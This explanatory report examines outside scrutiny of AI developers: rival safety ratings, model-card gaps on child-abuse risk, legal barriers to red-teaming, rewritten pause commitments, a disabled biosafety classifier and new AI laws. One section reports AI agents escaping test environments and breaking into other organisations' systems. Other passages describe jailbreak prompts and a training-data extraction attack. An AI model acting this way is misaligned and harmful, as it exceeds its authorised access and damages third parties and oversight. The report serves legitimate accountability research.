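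The ratings also disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind, but much less when only the companies' frameworks are compared. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the AI Safety Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead, at 2.01 to 1.32. Stelling and colleagues explain that they looked for explicit commitments. Meta had described how its models might contribute to a catastrophe, whereas Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other ratings also counted safety research and model cards. For frameworks alone, the index's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−.

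Both ratings put Anthropic first, but they are not independent of each other. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence, though its own panel did the grading. SaferAI also has a conflict of interest because it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. It disclosed this and published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether it favoured G42. Readers of the AI Safety Index can't check individual reviewers in the same way.

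SaferAI's scores measure only what companies have promised, so the study is most useful for showing what is feasible. A company that adopted the industry's best provision on each criterion would score 51%, about one and a half times Anthropic's score. A developer would struggle to argue that such a provision is impractical when a competitor has already adopted it.

### Checking documents and products directly

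Outsiders can also check one specific risk across many products. In *Position*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) examined the risk that people would use AI to make child sexual abuse material. They searched the public model cards and system cards of 14 popular image and video generators for any evaluation concerning children, explicit content or abuse material.

Five of the 14 had no card: Grok Imagine, Luma, Midjourney, Pika and Runway's Gen 4.5. Six others, including Google's Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1, had cards that reported no evaluation of any of the three subjects. The card for OpenAI's DALL-E 3 covered explicit content but not children. Only the cards for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 covered all three subjects.

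Kale and colleagues warn that a missing evaluation does not mean that safeguards are missing. But the review shows that a parent, a school or a legislator could not use developers' cards to compare most of these products. Companies have reason to keep some details private to avoid helping offenders, but they can say that they test for this risk without explaining how to get around their safeguards.

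Researchers who distrust a company's safety documents can test its product for most kinds of harm. But under American law, testing whether a model can produce child sexual abuse images is a crime, because generating them is illegal even for research. Hotlines that may lawfully store this material can't test AI models for the ability to produce it. Law enforcement can, but may lack the money or expertise. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers check models for this risk. Kale and colleagues want policymakers to allow secure testing by vetted institutions.

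In the meantime, researchers use harmless substitutes. Even if a developer removes abuse material from its training data, a model might still produce it by combining what it learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography. To test whether models combine ideas this way, Kale and colleagues trained small image generators on people with a certain hair colour and, separately, on people wearing glasses. The models could produce people with both features without having seen any examples of the combination. In one test, 64 pictures of people in glasses were enough to get the combination about 9% of the time. Commercial generators are much larger and may behave differently, but the experiment suggests that even a true claim to have removed illegal images can provide little reassurance.

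Dangerous capabilities are easier to compare when researchers may lawfully test them. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI ranked four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to make them reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*).

### What holds outside researchers back

To find out whether a chatbot will help with an attack, a researcher has to make the same requests as an attacker. The company's terms of service usually forbid such requests, and its monitoring software may not be able to distinguish the two people. If each project carried a 10% risk of losing their account, a researcher who ran ten projects would have a 65% chance of losing it at least once.

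Companies can also ban people whose findings embarrass them. In late 2023 the film artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films, and Midjourney banned him. A ban can stop a researcher from checking whether the company has fixed the problem.

The legal risk comes mainly from two American laws, one against unauthorised access to computers and one against bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is unclear whether testing a chatbot for racial bias counts as security research. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from the second law for research on the trustworthiness of AI, partly because it thought the researchers' difficulties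 came from the companies' terms of service.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues (2024), proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers, or suspend their accounts, if they test systems in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, universities or other independent bodies could vet people in advance, or companies could offer a proper appeal after a suspension. The paper argues that companies' own researcher access programmes are a poor substitute, because a company that chooses its testers can favour friendly ones.

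*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for researchers to report flaws, company programmes that accept reports on more than security bugs, and a shared centre that passes each report to every affected company. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models too, so telling only one developer can leave the rest exposed.

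Companies have adopted parts of the 2024 proposal. After seeing a draft, OpenAI extended its legal protection for security researchers to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the limits remained unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for many companies, published a standard promise to protect good-faith AI research, which applies only at companies that adopt it.

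Leading developers also pay people to find flaws. OpenAI has offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would defeat all of a model's biological safeguards, but it chose who could take part and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements. Such programmes may well make products safer, but they do little to make developers accountable, because only the company learns what the testers found, and it decides whether to tell anyone.

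### The November 2026 statement about Anthropic

Outsiders can also challenge a company's overall reputation. On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* with a coalition. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation in its own interest.

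About 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026), and more than 1,000 by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter. The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) also highlights Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Verdon rarely agrees in public with people who want AI development to stop. But the signatories probably have very different ideas about what a safe AI company would do, so their number is weak evidence for any particular charge.

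Anthropic had answered a similar accusation in September, when a departing researcher said it was "gambling with our lives". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. It pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy.

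This reply answers only some of the November charges. Good safeguards on current models don't show that building self-improving ones is wise. Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is coming anyway and that developers who care about safety should be among the leaders, which its critics regard as an excuse for racing. On the pledges, the critics are right that Anthropic weakened its policy, but "quietly" is unfair if it refers to the commitment to pause, which Anthropic dropped openly.

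Tegmark signed the statement four months after his institute's index had ranked Anthropic first. The two positions are compatible, because Anthropic came first with only a C+, and the reviewers gave it a D+ for existential safety. A company that advertises its first place is claiming to be better than its competitors, which doesn't show that it meets the absolute standard the signatories apply.

The statement did not prevent the share sale. Ten days later, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion that was losing allies in the safety movement. The signatories had not asked for any specific change, so it will be hard to tell whether they influenced the company. Critics can more easily follow up on the institute's specific recommendations, such as reversing the change to the pause commitment.

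### When outside pressure has changed something

The clearest success comes from older technology. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who later co-led Google's Ethical AI team, tested three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. They needed no access beyond what customers had. The software made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini then repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies that the original study had not named. The error rates for women with darker skin were:

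| Company | Original study | August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies that the researchers had publicly criticised improved a great deal, while the other two, Amazon and Kairos, were about as bad as those three had been. This is good evidence that publicity mattered, although it was not a randomised trial and nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored earlier. The researchers had published a specific failure that anyone could re-test, and fixing it made the product better for customers.

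Tests of ChatGPT had a less complete result. In 2023 researchers found that asking it to repeat one word forever could make it print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They extracted more than 10,000 passages for about $200. They told OpenAI in August and waited 90 days before publishing, and ChatGPT then began to refuse such requests. The researchers pointed out that blocking these requests did not remove the memorised text from the model.

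Scorecards have a weaker record. They can clearly prompt disclosure, as when companies' replies raised the average score in the 2025 transparency index by almost 10 points, but it is harder to show that they change how companies behave. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), Anthropic scored 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had improved, while Anthropic's score had barely changed. But new laws in California and Europe took effect during that year and could account for some of the improvement. All three companies had also weakened their pledges to pause, against the reviewers' advice.

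Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects recruitment or their relations with regulators. For example, Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel (2010) found that American companies with poor environmental ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than other companies did. AI developers compete intensely for researchers, so a bad grade could hurt them too. But graders can't see what happens inside a company, so a dishonest one might find it cheaper to improve its documents than its practices.

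Recruitment may help explain why OpenAI and, two months later, Anthropic gave up their non-disparagement agreements in 2024. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post critical of Anthropic, alleges that the company acted only because of the outcry over OpenAI. The timing is consistent with that claim but does not prove it.

xAI's image generator is a harder case. In August 2025 the Consumer Federation of America asked regulators to investigate its tool for making sexual images, but the tool stayed available. Around the new year, users of X, the social network that xAI owned, found that Grok would undress people in photographs, including children. In mid-January 2026 X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people in this way. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access to Grok, and Ofcom, the British media regulator, had opened an investigation. Outsiders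 supplied the evidence, but xAI announced these restrictions only after governments had begun to act.

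## Company promises compared with later conduct and legal duties

Outsiders can put more pressure on a company that has made a specific promise, because they can ask whether it kept it. To check a promise, a researcher takes a dated statement, decides what would count as keeping it, and looks for public evidence of what the company did. The second step is often the hardest, because the company chose the wording. If a company promises a report on every "significant" new model, the researcher has to decide which models are significant, how soon the report is due and how much it must contain. A researcher who decides these points only after seeing what the company did can reach almost any verdict.

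### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the companies had kept their promises.

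The researchers turned the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, well below the 89.4% agreement for the 2025 transparency index. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording. For example, the companies had promised to protect children without saying how.

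The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps sell them. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams adequate resources or authority, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

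Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where 11 of them got zero. Wang and colleagues report the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits their other results. Five companies scored above zero and none met all three indicators, so together they earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 20.8%. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because companies without products that generate them usually got full credit. The eight companies with such products averaged 84%.

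A company can score zero and still have kept its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its defences against theft private. Anthropic was the only company to show that it had a programme for detecting insider threats, so the other 15 scored zero. If 12 of the 16 companies actually had such a programme, 11 of those zeros would be wrong.

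A point can mislead too, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did something that undermined those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what a company did, since it may have planned to do the same things anyway.

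Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish what they have done on each commitment, for instance six months after making it. Anthropic keeps a public page of this kind. Six months after the White House Accord of September 2026 would be late March 2027.

### Late and missing reports

Lateness should be easier to establish than most breaches, because a model's release and its safety report both have dates. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised the White House reports on all significant new models covered by its commitments. It published a six-page card about three weeks later. Google had labelled the first version "experimental" and treated the card as due at general availability. Critics replied that the public could already use the model. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking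 a similar pledge from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. The disputes about Google and OpenAI both depended on how the company classified its own model, as "experimental" in Google's case and as not "frontier" in OpenAI's. A promise to publish by a specific date, such as the first day any member of the public could use the model, would have left less to argue about.

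Reporting has improved in some respects. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a separate report on the tests that its safety framework requires. But a company can publish a long system card and still omit something it promised. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control" dangers, but had not done so for its latest models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the accusation and, as its title suggests, such omissions may now be illegal.

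### Promises that companies rewrote

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. According to Axios, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all been "moving the goalposts" by weakening or dropping commitments to pause development if their models reached specified danger thresholds.

The first reason Anthropic (2026) gave for its February rewrite was that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high. Longer studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Anthropic also wrote that governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, so the joint action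 it had hoped for had not happened.

Anthropic argued that no company could build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes a roadmap of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals and grades its own progress.

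These reasons are serious, because if one careful developer stops while the others continue, less careful developers may end up leading the field. But Anthropic writes that when it made the original policy, it recognised that it would probably be unable to provide some later safeguards alone. The promise to pause was meant for that situation, so Anthropic withdrew it partly because the situation was likely to arise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

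Whether this counts as a broken promise depends on which version of the policy a checker uses. A checker who used only the current version would find nothing wrong, while one who used the 2023 version would record that Anthropic had withdrawn its most important commitment. Anthropic changed the policy before it reached the higher levels, so it did not openly refuse to pause when the old text required it.

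Other developers have made their safeguards depend on competitors too. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind has argued that one developer's precautions do much less good if the rest of the field doesn't adopt them. Under such conditions, one company's decision to relax its safeguards can release all the others from their commitments. If four companies each independently had a 90% chance of keeping their safeguards, the chance that all four would do so would be only about 66%.

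Smaller changes can also matter. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of policy versions that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It disclosed this and extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushed tests would be worse. In May 2025, eight days before it activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the range of insiders that the security standard had to stop.

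In May 2026 Anthropic reworded its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, from a model that could "significantly help" people develop novel weapons to one that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's statement in August that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Someone applying the old wording might have concluded that the models met the threshold. Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the threat it is worried about.

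Mowshowitz expects developers to reword a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to take precautions if a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold, so he doesn't think the policies are worthless. He accepts that companies sometimes need to loosen their rules, but wants them to have much stronger justification for doing so, especially when a release is pending.

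Frequent revisions make it harder to check a company's conduct against its promises. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy in the first 29 months and five in the four and a half months up to 8 July 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect. Not every change weakened the policy. In April 2026, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers. The policy's change log links to marked-up comparisons for most of the smaller revisions, but not for the February rewrite. A developer could make its promises more dependable by delaying any change that weakens them, for example by six months, so that it couldn't drop a rule just as the rule began to apply.

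### A safeguard that was switched off

When a company promises a safeguard, outsiders usually see only the company's description of it. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter protections against biological misuse, including classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. An internal setting had turned off the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find problems without checking the raw transcripts.

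Anyone who compared Anthropic's promise with its public documents during those eleven months would probably have concluded that the company had kept the promise. In its first risk report, published in February 2026, Anthropic overlooked the contractors' platforms and rated the risk as very low. The public learned of the gap only when Anthropic disclosed it in the next report, on 14 August.

To look for misuse, Anthropic had one of its models check everything the contractors and staff had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers, and 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 from the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

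The 378 conversations deserve more attention than they got. Anthropic acknowledged that one of its vendors could probably have hired someone with bad intentions for that kind of exercise. The review found nothing concerning in 30 transcripts, but at the usual 95% confidence level, as many as about 34 of the 378 could still be concerning. The review would also have missed any dangerous conversation that the model failed to flag. Still, most of the conversations were short, and Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

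Anthropic raised its rating for February from "very low" to "low" and warned that similar problems were probably now more likely to exist elsewhere. No regulator has publicly penalised the company. Mowshowitz credits it for revealing mistakes it did not have to disclose.

But Anthropic still chose what to reveal. It used its own model, Claude, to compare a draft of the August report with internal records. Claude criticised the company for redacting an entire incident, which Claude rated among the most informative about alignment, and suggested that Anthropic could have published a less detailed account of it. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them with the report.

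### Agents that left their test environments

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity, and OpenAI said it had also noticed the activity.

Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. A testing partner's environment had been open to the internet by mistake. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company identified the incidents on 24 July, told the affected organisations on 27 July and informed the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not detected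 anything.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, after a much larger search. It dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. In June 2026, public evidence would have shown no incidents at either company, but that would have been a weak reason to conclude that none had occurred.

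OpenAI shut down the research prototype involved and said it had asked METR and Redwood Research to assess what had happened (OpenAI, 2026). In August, Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI and the two outside groups had published their findings. Anthropic also planned a review by METR, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Members of the US Congress, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Anthropic on 10 August for logs and answers about the incidents. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the company's reply insufficient. Anthropic had not provided the logs or said how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised environments in the past year. Casar also pointed out that an OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised communication by the models in late May, but nobody had escalated the warning.

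Anthropic said that its normal safeguards for released products would have prevented the incidents. Casar replied that nobody outside the company could test this without the logs. Anthropic had already said that it couldn't yet release more transcripts because it had to protect the affected organisations. That is a good reason not to publish the transcripts, but a weaker one for refusing to show them to Congress in confidence. A letter from individual members of Congress, unlike a subpoena, cannot compel an answer.

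Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman runs an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, and both support a bill to license outside verifiers. Their argument fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's, since Hugging Face could have disclosed OpenAI's itself. OpenAI's disclosure led directly to Anthropic's search, so requiring one company to disclose failures might reveal problems at others.

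### Laws that apply to published statements

Nobody could fine a company just for breaking its 2023 commitments, but several newer laws and some much older ones can hold developers legally responsible for what they publish.

| Law | Who can enforce it | Maximum penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | Complaints about OpenAI, but no known penalty |
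| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic planned |
| Consumer-deception law | State attorneys general, among others | Varies; $10,000 per violation sought in Florida | Florida and California are suing OpenAI |
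| US securities law | Securities regulator and investors | Fines and compensation for investors' losses | No known case about Anthropic's safety statements |

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a voluntary promise can become a legal duty once a developer includes it in its framework. These developers must also publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

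Under SB 53, a developer still decides what to promise, and it can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore not by itself have prevented Anthropic from dropping a commitment to pause. Anthropic also has a separate document for these legal requirements, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking a promise in the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically violate its legal duty to follow the compliance framework.

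In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against misalignment in models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had put GPT-5.3-Codex in that category but apparently had not implemented the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also operate by itself for long periods. It admitted that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

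The watchdog thought OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Otherwise a developer can write an unclear promise and choose the easier reading once the promise becomes inconvenient. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said SB 53 demands so little of developers that breaking it would be particularly embarrassing. The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but did not confirm an investigation.

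In response to the Hugging Face incident, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Unlike Casar's letters, a subpoena creates a legal duty to answer. Bonta said his team was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

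It is less certain that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the incident. Most of the incidents the law covers as enacted involve death, injury or large-scale harm, so it may not cover a break-in that hurts nobody during a test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which originally opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it.

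The penalty is small for companies of this size. A developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. An investigation may worry the developer more, because it can expose internal documents and delay products. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance in other states and abroad.

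AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar laws in New York and Illinois on safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The act is not yet in force, so no developer has faced a penalty under it.

### The European Union

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and restrict their sale. A developer with yearly turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading information, so a false answer to the Commission is riskier for a developer than a vague claim on its website.

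The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The public may see only a summary, so the reports make developers accountable more to the regulator than to the public.

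Signatories also agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days of learning of it. If Anthropic's three incidents qualified, its report was due by 29 July, the day before it told the public. Anthropic's public account mentions notifying its testing partner and the affected organisations but not a regulator, though the company may have notified one privately.

The AI Office was looking into both companies in October, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), but lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. The developers can argue that they intended to run closed tests, but the Commission can answer that the models reached real companies and that one of the OpenAI models was already on sale.

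Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month. Opening an investigation would not mean the Commission had found a violation. If it accepts the exemption, the tests that reveal the most dangerous behaviour could largely fall outside the law.

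### Deception and securities law

State attorneys general can also use consumer law. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses them of hiding serious risks from ChatGPT's users and suppressing internal safety warnings. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation, compensation and a court order changing the company's conduct. The total penalty would depend heavily on whether the court counted each misleading statement or each customer who saw it as a violation.

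In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and makes its other allegations "upon information and belief". It is easy to prove what OpenAI said, but proving that the company knew its statements were false usually takes internal documents. OpenAI may have to hand those over if the lawsuit survives its early stages.

In November California also sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Both states still have to prove their allegations. Vague boasts are hard to challenge under such laws because courts tend to treat them as ordinary sales talk. For example, Anthropic's claim to have "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" would be hard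 to disprove, but a claim that its classifiers covered all traffic would have been false for eleven months.

Anthropic took on further duties when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Under American law, investors can sue a company over a false statement or misleading omission in the document it files for such a sale, and they usually don't have to prove that it meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that manage the sale can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so they have a reason of their own to question the company's safety claims.

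This may encourage franker statements. Anthropic's filing first disclosed that the company might soon meet its threshold for AI-accelerated research, and then that it had done so. But securities law protects people who lose money on shares. If a company hid a danger to the public and its share price never fell, investors would have no losses to recover.
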